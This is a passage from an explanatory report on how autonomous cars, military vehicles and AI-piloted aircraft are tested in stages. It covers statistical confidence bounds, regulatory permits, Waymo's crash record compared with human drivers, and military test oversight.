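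They give an example in which an assessor is 80% confident, after simulation and closed-course tests, that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres. Each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, and the developer wants at least a 90% chance of no mishap at each step. With *P* = 0.8, this allows *k* = 3. After one car drives for a month without a mishap, the developer may run three cars for the next month. The record is then four car-months, which would justify 12 more. The developer runs nine cars for the third month, which brings the record to 13 car-months. That would justify 39 more, so the nine cars can continue for about 4.3 months.

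The whole programme covers 52 car-months, or 520,000 kilometres. At one accident in 100 million kilometres, a good car would have about a 0.5% chance of an accident over that distance, so treating its rate as zero makes little difference. The 10% risks also do not add up indefinitely, because if the assessor's 80% is right, the chance of a mishap in the whole programme is no more than about 20%.

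In the first month, the car has no road record, so the formula guarantees only an 80% chance of a month without mishaps, the figure the assessor started with, and the developer wants 90%. A backup claim that even a faulty car has a mishap no more than about once in 14,000 kilometres would raise that chance to 90%. Closed-course testing could plausibly support this claim, though it could not come close to demonstrating a rate of one accident in 100 million kilometres.

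The approximation fails once the fleet drives much further. A car that averages one accident per 100 million kilometres has about a 10% chance of an accident within 10 million kilometres, and about a 50% chance within 70 million. An early accident might then be due to bad luck or an unsafe car, and Bishop and colleagues say that their method can't yet distinguish the two. After far more driving, there are enough accidents to use ordinary statistics.

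### What ends the forecast

The formula assumes that the vehicle and the mix of situations it meets will stay as they were when the record was collected. This is a particular problem at the start, because one test van can't drive in every town where a future fleet will work.

Strictly speaking, the vans' record applies only to the software they were running, so a software update ends it. This hardly matters in a mine, where operators of critical equipment traditionally avoid changes. Developers of cars for general use still change their software often, so the forecast would hold only for the short time between updates.

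A single mishap has the most drastic effect, because it proves that the van has a dangerous fault and so reduces the probability of "no fault" to zero. Since the assessor has not specified how dangerous a faulty van might be, the least favourable conclusion is that it is very dangerous. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this as realistic. When a product with a reputation for having no design faults fails, its makers normally withdraw it until they have repaired the fault, or until they have shown that the design was not to blame or that the fault is rare enough to accept. Littlewood and Wright note in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that such software is commonly required to have every known fault removed. The repaired version is a new product, so the assessor needs a new value of *P* for it.

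This makes the method suitable for an early period in which a safe vehicle should have no mishaps. The method limits only the chance that at least one mishap occurs, so a regulator who is prepared to accept some accidents and wants to limit their number needs a different calculation.

### Carrying evidence across an update

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows a past record to be used as evidence only if it concerns an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, because a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable. They would let the assessor use the old record, together with a stated confidence that the new version is no worse.

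Confidence that a new version is better than the old one can come from several sources. If developers have fixed a known defect, the new version should fail less often, and the remaining doubt depends on how often similar fixes have made things worse. If they have rebuilt the software with better methods, the new version will probably be better, but it might be worse because good methods occasionally produce poor software.

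The strongest case is an added safety monitor that can only stop the van. Ideally, the new van then fails only in situations where the old van would have failed too, so its failure rate can't be higher, even if nobody knows either rate. Some doubt remains even here, because a monitor that brakes without cause on a fast road could create a new danger.

This doubt lowers the guaranteed chance of avoiding a mishap. Suppose the old version's record guarantees at least a 94% chance of no mishap over the next stretch, and the assessor is 95% sure that the new version is no worse. If the doubt about the update is unrelated to how safe the old version was, the new version has at least a 0.95 × 0.94, or 89%, chance of no mishap, so one update nearly doubles the possible risk, from 6% to 11%. If the assessor is instead 99% sure that each update is no worse than the last, ten updates in quick succession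 lower the guarantee from 94% to about 85%.

These figures are based on the assumption that every harmful update is certain to cause a mishap, so a backup claim about the new version would improve them. But it is optimistic to assume that the two doubts are unrelated. Salako and colleagues do not assume this, and in their calculations a very long record from an earlier setting could even lower confidence in the new setting. Bishop and colleagues say that combining such methods with the confidence horizon still needs research.

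### Relying on feedback after release

Koopman and Wagner expect some doubt about a self-driving car's safety to remain after pre-release testing. Under their *positive trust balance* approach, developers test as much as is feasible, follow sound engineering practice, use feedback from the road to correct problems, and maintain a safety culture strong enough to make the other three work. At release, the evidence has to support a reasonable expectation that the car will be safe enough, although the margin of error may still include unacceptable outcomes.

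They illustrate the remaining doubt with a developer that simulates 10 billion miles from 100 million miles of recorded driving and checks the results with 10 million miles of road tests. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. If 1,000 different situations are each this rare, about 370 will be missing from the recordings, and cars in service will meet one of those 370 about every 270,000 miles. Some may be harmless, but the developer has no evidence about how the cars will handle them.

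Koopman and Wagner therefore want developers to investigate every incident, including near misses, rather than wait for crashes to form a clear pattern. If near misses are much more common than crashes and have the same causes, developers can correct many faults before they hurt anyone. Koopman and Wagner also warn against releasing a poor car on the grounds that later updates will fix it. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a developer is making that excuse or sincerely following their approach, since both involve releasing a car whose safety is uncertain and improving it afterwards.

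Koopman and Wagner's approach doesn't specify how large the first fleet may be or how fast it may grow. The confidence horizon does, but only while the software stays the same, and their approach relies on changing the software whenever feedback reveals a problem. A developer could combine the two by keeping the software fixed during each expansion and using the horizon to limit the fleet. After a repair, the developer would shrink the fleet until the new version had its own record. This would be slow, and urgent repairs could not wait until an expansion ended. People near the first vehicles would also still face some of the risk that Lin and colleagues hoped to remove by testing.

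### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies to test autonomous vehicles first with a safety driver and then without one before applying for commercial deployment, under rules adopted on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Cars and other light vehicles must drive 50,000 miles in each of the two stages, and heavy trucks must drive 500,000.

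The company must also submit a *safety case*, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The department must be satisfied of this before it approves deployment. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". Robotaxi companies must also meet requirements set by the state's utilities commission.

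The mileage shows very little by itself. Even 50,000 miles without a crash give an upper bound of 60 crashes per million miles, while human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied had about 4 reported crashes per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its system matches the human death rate, a company would need 5,500 times the distance. The miles may expose common faults and help to support a backup claim, but the other evidence in the safety case has to show that the risk is low.

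California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that require a new approval:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours of operation

For each application, the company must update its safety case and complete another 25,000 test miles for a light vehicle or 250,000 for a heavy truck. Under these rules, a record from one setting therefore does not fully cover another.

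A software update is not on the list, so it needs a new approval only if it causes one of the listed changes. The rules require companies to provide updates needed for safety, and a privately owned car may not drive itself until it has received the updates that the manufacturer has validated and released. This keeps known faults off the road, but the software in use may differ from the software that drove the test miles.

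A larger fleet is not on the list either. Suppose a company's vans have driven the required 50,000 driverless miles without a mishap, and an assessor is 90% confident that they have no dangerous fault. With *k* = 5, the record supports another 250,000 miles at a 6% risk. A hundred vans each driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in 25 days, and a thousand would take two and a half. The department can cut a fleet's size, area or hours, or require test drivers again. It can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, but with a thousand vans on the road it might have only days to find one.

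## What has the record of driverless cars shown?

Waymo is the best-documented case of a developer moving from simulators and closed courses to wide public use. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the project began at Google in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. The table shows how far its cars had driven with nobody in the driver's seat.

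| Date | Driverless miles |
|---|---|
| During 2020, in Phoenix | 74,000 |
| By October 2023 | 7.1 million |
| By January 2025 | 56.7 million |
| By December 2025 | 170.7 million |
| By March 2026 | More than 220 million |
| By June 2026 | 271.3 million |

### What was known at the launch

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles that cars drove themselves with trained operators aboard. According to the paper, that distance was enough to detect moderate to large differences in how often less severe collisions happen.

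Driving 6.1 million miles was much too little to assess severe crashes. Waymo now estimates that human drivers in Phoenix have 0.10 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone. Over 6.1 million miles they would have about 0.6 such crashes, and more than half the time they would have none. Even if driverless cars had no such crashes over that distance, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.49 per million miles, about five times the human rate.

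The first public passengers in Phoenix therefore got into cars with almost no road record on serious injuries. The case for carrying them had to rest on simulation, the mock town and engineering judgement. The small scale of the service also protected people. Even if the cars had been ten times as dangerous as human drivers, they would have had only about a 7% chance of a serious-injury crash in the 74,000 miles they drove in 2020.

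### Comparisons with human drivers

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, analysed Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles. They reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers, or about three crashes over that distance where human drivers would have had 20. This is persuasive evidence about injuries in general but almost no evidence about the most serious injuries.

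The same group's larger study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The group took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and its mileage from the company's website. The human benchmark used police-reported crashes and state mileage estimates, limited to the vehicle types, road types and places that matched Waymo's operations. The group compared rates of crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag inflated, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death. Waymo's rate was lower for all three, by more than chance would explain.

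They also sorted the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%) and 91% fewer airbag crashes (76 to 98%). Waymo also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It was not significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 types, although some types had so few crashes that a modest increase could have gone undetected.

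Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, using much the same method. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than its human benchmark, or 55 fewer. The observed and expected counts follow from those two numbers. If people would have had *E* such crashes and Waymo had *O*, then

*E* − *O* = 55 and *O*/*E* = 1 − 0.948 = 0.052,

so *E* = 55/0.948, or about 58, and *O* is about 3. The published rates give nearly the same answer, since 0.21 per million miles over 271.3 million miles is 57. The same calculation for the other two outcomes gives the rest of the table.

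| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag inflating in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

With only three serious-injury crashes, chance could noticeably affect the estimated reduction. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%, compared with a narrower 77% to 85%, also approximate, for airbag crashes. The serious-injury count could also rise, because Waymo doesn't include a crash in that category until it has the police report.

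Nearly half of the avoided injury crashes were at intersections, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. More than half of the serious crashes expected from human drivers, about 32, were in the San Francisco area, so the headline figure depends heavily on the benchmark for that area.

### Deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference from human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would be just short of the 275 million they required to show that driverless cars match the human rate.

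But at least two crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars had killed people by the end of 2025. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other vehicles. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo and died after another car struck him. These are probably two of the three crashes in Waymo's most serious category.

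Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death. Both crashes still count, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit by someone else. Two fatal crashes in 271 million miles give an upper confidence bound of about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice Kalra and Paddock's rate. This comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo, because that rate counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. The record is compatible with Waymo's cars being much less likely than human drivers to be in a fatal crash, but also with no improvement.

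Two kinds of indirect evidence favour the cars. The large fall in serious injuries makes a rise in deaths unlikely, though fatal crashes differ in type from other crashes. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of a driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation covered only crashes that human drivers had, so it could not reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

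Serious crashes have continued since June 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports that in July a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian and then swerved across the road into a Waymo. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis* reports that in November an oncoming car hit a Waymo stopped at an intersection in Phoenix, and three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Both crashes may enter Waymo's count, but they would barely change the comparison with human drivers, who would be expected to have about 17 serious crashes over the miles Waymo drives in those four and a half months.

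### Empty cars

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, criticised Waymo's figures in a letter to a Senate committee in February 2026. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that the group found 45% of the crashes Waymo reported involved no passengers. Having no passengers lowers the injury rate regardless of how well the cars drive.

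Waymo accepts that this explains part of the benefit, but replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash and that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag point is stronger, because crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries.

If 45% of Waymo's miles were empty and all 183 injury crashes happened in the other 55%, which is an extreme assumption, the rate with passengers aboard would be 1.23 injury crashes per million miles. That is still 67% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Empty cars can account for a substantial part of the difference in injuries, as Jang's comparison suggested, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

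Empty driving also adds traffic. Streetsblog USA (2026) cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total driving by over 80% before crashes rose, which understates its case. If a Waymo has 18% of the human injury rate, it could drive about 4.6 extra miles for each human-driven mile it replaces before injuries increased. This calculation does not account for congestion.

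The campaign group also found that about 80% of Waymo's crashes were rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for people. A higher share can reflect a larger fall in other types of crash rather than a defect. Human drivers would have had 169 front-to-rear injury crashes out of 1,024, or 17%, while Waymo had 88 out of 183, or 48%. The number of front-to-rear crashes fell by almost half, but their share nearly tripled because other types fell further. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than people did, and that other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often.

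### The benchmark and who calculated it

When comparing its cars with human drivers, Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. It doesn't make this adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes. Waymo also weights all its benchmarks towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. This is a reasonable way to compare the same conditions, but it can't correct for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

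The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says nobody has good enough mileage data to calculate a local crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. Goodall estimated that his model driver would crash at about two-thirds of the overall rate. If the same ratio held for injury crashes, Waymo would still have roughly 73% fewer of them than such drivers. For serious crashes, halving the benchmark would leave 29 expected, compared with three observed. The choice of human standard therefore matters much less for a car with these results than for one that is slightly better than average.

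The results apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have driven few miles, and the cities it covers get no appreciable snow. According to Quartz, the cars use only roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Another complaint is that Waymo assesses its own safety. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answered "We Don't Know". Peer review and public crash reports partly address the concern about self-assessment, and Teoh and colleagues provide an outside check. They calculated that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own.

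Their results by city are more mixed. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco result may be weaker largely because they used the wider urban area as the benchmark. Measured against Scanlon and colleagues' higher figure for the county, Waymo's rate would be about 72% lower. The county is probably the closer match because Waymo drives mostly in the dense parts of the region.

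Even this outside study relied on mileage that Waymo published voluntarily. Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as the human one, which is hard to believe. Jang avoids relying on mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for all driverless operators. The results are broadly consistent with those of Kusano and colleagues, though this method cannot measure crash rates.

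The precision of a crash rate depends on the number of crashes, not on how far everyone else drives, and 80 airbag crashes are enough to estimate a rate to within about 22%. The campaign group's research director called Waymo's mileage "a drop in the bucket" because Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. His objection is stronger for deaths, which are much rarer than airbag crashes.

Citywide data show no visible benefit, as Streetsblog NYC (2026) points out, because Waymo does so little of the driving. Its 4 million miles a week are well under 1% of the driving in its areas, so a city's crash total would hardly change even if its cars never crashed.

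### School buses

Some dangerous behaviour never appears in crash statistics. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove past them. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin documented 19 violations. In one of them, a car moved off while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

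The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025. In December, Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 cars for a software update that it said it had already installed by mid-November. The violations continued, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry, according to CBS News.

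NHTSA began a further investigation on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 cars, to find out whether the update had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing. It also replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

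A stopped school bus is easy to anticipate and to stage on a closed course with dummies. Waymo presumably tested the update before installing it, yet school districts observing real buses found that it was not enough. A crash rate would not reveal this fault, because the 25 documented violations involved no collision. These counts also don't show whether Waymo's cars pass stopped buses more often than human drivers do, because that comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each encountered.

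Both federal agencies are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Hawkins reports that the car was travelling at about 17 miles an hour before it braked and, by Waymo's account, had slowed to about 6 when it hit the child, who had minor injuries. He also describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such delays could be fatal, but they rarely appear in the federal data.

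### Cruise

Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared about a million driverless miles by Waymo with about three-quarters of a million by Cruise, and found that Cruise had more crashes per mile. Cruise's crashes also seem to have been more serious. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of them would or might have been reported to the police, compared with 18 to 19% for the other companies.

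In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her 20 feet. The company suspended its operations nationwide. techyes.pages.dev (2023) reported that Cruise had allegedly withheld video of the incident from regulators and faced fines of up to $1.5 million. The programme later shut down.

Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for the driverless-taxi companies Cruise and Zoox because neither published enough mileage data. American law requires companies to report crashes but not miles. The study counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, including those with a safety operator, but without mileage, Zoox's low count could reflect either a very safe fleet or a small one. Waymo's record therefore does not show how safe driverless cars are in general.

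### What testing without people contributed

Cruise and Waymo had both passed through California's staged permits for driverless operation, so passing did not show which fleet would do better. It is also impossible to tell how much of Waymo's success came from simulators and closed courses, because no similar company skipped them. The closed tests gave Waymo grounds to start, but comparing its cars with human drivers required miles driven among people.

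That comparison took years. Waymo's current benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so even a fleet with no serious crashes would need to drive about 14 million miles to show that it was as safe. By October 2023, three years after opening to the public, Waymo had driven about half that distance without a driver. In the meantime, as expected from the first-generation problem, its passengers and the people around its cars faced a risk that was still uncertain, though in hindsight they were probably safer than they would have been with human drivers.

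The 271 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Waymo says that dividing them by version would leave too few miles for a useful comparison. The record is therefore better evidence about how Waymo develops and releases software than about the version now on the road. The school-bus update shows that this process can allow the release of a repair that does not fully work.

As the fleet grows, a new fault could affect more driving before it is found. Claims Journal has reported plans for 20,000 cars, about five times the present number. If each drives as far as Waymo's cars do now, the larger fleet would cover about 20 million miles a week. A version with a new fault could then drive 271 million miles in about 14 weeks, as far as all the earlier versions together drove in six years.

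## How are military vehicles and unarmed robots tested in stages?

Military testers use much the same stages as car companies, from simulation to an empty range to trials with troops, but they have far less driving from which to estimate a failure rate. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week in a few cities. An army testing a driverless supply truck may have four prototypes, which its engineers keep redesigning, and may not know which country the truck will work in.

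### Test ranges and safety releases

The US armed forces divide testing into two kinds. In *developmental testing*, engineers check a machine against its specification by measuring things such as speed, braking and response time. In *operational testing*, ordinary troops use it on realistic missions, and testers judge whether it does the job. Frankl and colleagues' operational testing has a similar purpose, but the military exercises last only a few weeks, which is too short to estimate how often rare failures happen.

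*Testing of unmanned systems presents challenges* (Cast, 2009) describes how the US Army's Developmental Test Command certified that new machines were safe enough before soldiers handled them. The command issued *safety releases*, which let soldiers use a machine in a trial under stated limits, and *safety confirmations*, which support later decisions to buy or field it. Its executive director, James Johnson, pointed out that a remotely driven Humvee could lose contact with its operator and kill someone on the range. Project managers planned to give autonomous prototypes spare radios, an emergency-stop radio and a safety operator, but the final product would lack some of these protections. A clean test record achieved with all of them is therefore weaker evidence that the machine troops receive is safe.

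Safety tests can also change the design. SWORDS was a small ground robot with a gun that a soldier aimed and fired by remote control. *Ground Robotics Test and Evaluation* (Purdy, 2008), a presentation by the Pentagon official in charge of ground robotics, reports that SWORDS went through 1,111 hours of tests at Aberdeen Proving Ground. Engineers added a kill switch, added steps to the firing sequence, and prevented the gun from firing while the robot was moving. The operator had to keep the robot in sight and, after any loss of radio contact, arm the gun again from the beginning. Most of these changes slightly reduced the robot's performance.

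Even if SWORDS had no dangerous failure in those 1,111 hours, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be about one failure every 370 hours. The restrictions probably protected soldiers more than those hours did, because the restrictions limited the harm a failure could cause. Such restrictions are harder to apply to an autonomous robot, which is most useful where nobody can watch it. Purdy asked whether testers were ready to issue safety releases for armed autonomous robots, but did not answer.

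### The Pentagon's operational test office

Each service runs its own operational tests. Since 1983 a separate Pentagon office, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has overseen them and reported to Congress. By law, a major weapon programme may not enter full-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover unarmed vehicles, so a driverless supply truck goes through the ordinary test system.

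In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), describes the functions he was cutting as redundant and puts the saving at more than $300 million a year. The office had 126 civilian posts before the cuts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). (Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a lower figure of 94 staff.)

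The office has since regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's spending watchdog, lists civilian posts totalling 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Land warfare, the area most relevant to a supply truck, had 19 posts before the cuts, four just after them and five in January 2026. The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. It stopped overseeing some because they had ended or merged with others, and some because it had decided that oversight was no longer necessary.

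GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and too little expertise for some programmes. Staff also thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. This is plausible, but it is the opinion of people whose office had just shrunk, not a count of missed faults. Moore's account of developers asking for easier tests shows why someone outside the programme needs to apply the gates.

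New autonomous machines may be especially likely to escape this oversight, because the Pentagon can develop them through a fast-track route for prototypes. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route, according to a congressional letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026). The letter also quotes GAO's concern that the services might be using the route to avoid operational tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reviewed the Pentagon's test policies and made 13 recommendations. According to the letter, the Pentagon had not addressed any of them by August 2026.

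Outsiders can also see less of the test results now. The office has removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the office also owed Congress an account of how the cuts had affected testing and had not submitted it by May 2026.

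### A fighter aircraft with AI pilots

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began preparing AI pilots for air combat in 2019. In August 2020, the AI pilots fought one another in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced human pilot in a simulator. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports a score of five out of five against humans. However, the AI pilots had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that prevent damage to the aircraft. The score therefore showed skill in a simulator but provided almost no evidence that the software could fly safely.

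Before live flights, teams tested their software in simulation and then with the real hardware in the loop, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the agency had also planned a stage with smaller aircraft but skipped it because the X-62A was available, which saved a year or more.

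In December 2022, AI pilots from two programmes flew the X-62A in 12 tests against simulated opponents, with a human safety pilot aboard. DARPA had no major problems but noticed some differences from the simulations. Engineers could change the software and fly again within hours, which Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* credits partly to a safety system that could disengage the AI.

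The X-62A first fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot in September 2023. It flew defensively at first, then attacked, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. If 1,200 miles an hour was the speed at which the aircraft approached each other, they would have covered 2,000 feet in just over a second, which would hardly have given a safety pilot time to correct a late mistake.

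Only the programme's simulated stages were free of people. In the flight tests, pilots sat inside the aircraft under test, which is the opposite of what Lin and colleagues recommended. This was still defensible, because the pilots were professionals who knew the risk and could take control themselves. Having them aboard also better protected everyone else.

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines a flight. Even if the software had never changed and all 21 flights had passed without a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the chance of such a failure would be 13% a flight. The flights justified further tests but were nowhere near enough to justify flying without a safety pilot.

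Some of the later work relies less on counting flights. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter for the X-62A. The filter continually calculates whether starting a standard recovery manoeuvre immediately would keep the aircraft within set limits on height, area and g-force. The pilot has full control when the aircraft is far from a limit. As the aircraft approaches one, the filter gradually blends in the recovery manoeuvre, overriding the pilot completely if necessary.

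In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a human pilot tried to exceed the aircraft's limits and never succeeded. Fourteen scenarios without a failure would not, on their own, rule out a failure rate of 19%. The stronger evidence is a mathematical proof that the filter keeps the aircraft within its limits, provided that the model of the aircraft is accurate. The flights helped to check that model. The proof does not cover whether an AI pilot makes good decisions within the limits.

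*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI pilots have since flown 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet under human supervision.

### The US Navy's drone boats

The US Navy's tests of autonomous boats have gone less smoothly. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbour in California when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. The Navy preliminarily found that the drone had received an "inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not say whether a person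 or a technical fault had sent it.

A few weeks later, a drone boat stalled during a test off the California coast. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported in August 2025 that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error. One problem was poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate software that controlled them.

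The collision was less worrying than the June accident because nobody was aboard either boat. Testing without people worked as intended, since it exposed a fault and damaged only equipment. The June accident happened before the boat reached open water, with a person at the other end of the tow rope. Even when a test area is empty, people can be at risk during towing, fuelling or repairs. A physical switch that disconnects the engine during those jobs would protect them even if the software received a wrong command.

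After the collision, the Pentagon's innovation unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. BlackSea, which made the drone in the June accident, was building dozens of its GARC boats a month, so the Navy risked ending up with any remaining fault in many boats.

A year later the Navy used the GARC in its first live-fire exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). In September 2026 it ordered 30 medium-sized drone vessels from three companies at around $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). A month later a medium drone boat was on its first deployment (Seck, 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*). Two accidents do not give a failure rate unless we know how many hours the boats spent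 at sea, and even then the small boats' record would be weak evidence about larger vessels.

### What 20,000 clean miles leave open

Suppose the Army tests four prototypes of a driverless supply truck on a range. Each drives 100 miles a day for 50 days, and together they cover 20,000 miles without a failure that would have injured anyone. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is 3/20,000, or 150 injuries per million miles. If human drivers cause one injury per million miles (an assumed figure), the test can't rule out that the truck is 150 times as dangerous as a human driver. A truck 50 times as dangerous would have a 37% chance of completing the test without such a failure.

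Testers would need 3 million clean miles to show that the trucks match the human rate. At a combined 400 miles a day, the four prototypes would take more than 20 years. Waymo's fleet now drives that far in less than a week. A larger military fleet would get there faster, but the Army would have to buy the trucks before it knew whether they were safe. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a DARPA experiment that also used only four uncrewed ground vehicles.

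Frequent redesign reduces the evidence further. If engineers replace the braking software after 15,000 miles, only the last 5,000 miles are direct evidence about the new version, and the bound rises to 600 injuries per million miles. The earlier miles still provide some evidence if the assessor is confident that the change made nothing worse.

The trucks may also be used in places the tests hardly covered. If only 200 of the 20,000 miles were on mountain tracks, the bound for mountain tracks is 15,000 injuries per million miles. An army that sends the trucks to a mountainous country would have almost no evidence from the tests that they are safe there.

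The 20,000 miles could still support limited use under Bishop and colleagues' confidence horizon if the Army could keep the conditions similar and had other evidence that the truck has no dangerous fault.

### When nobody knows the operational profile

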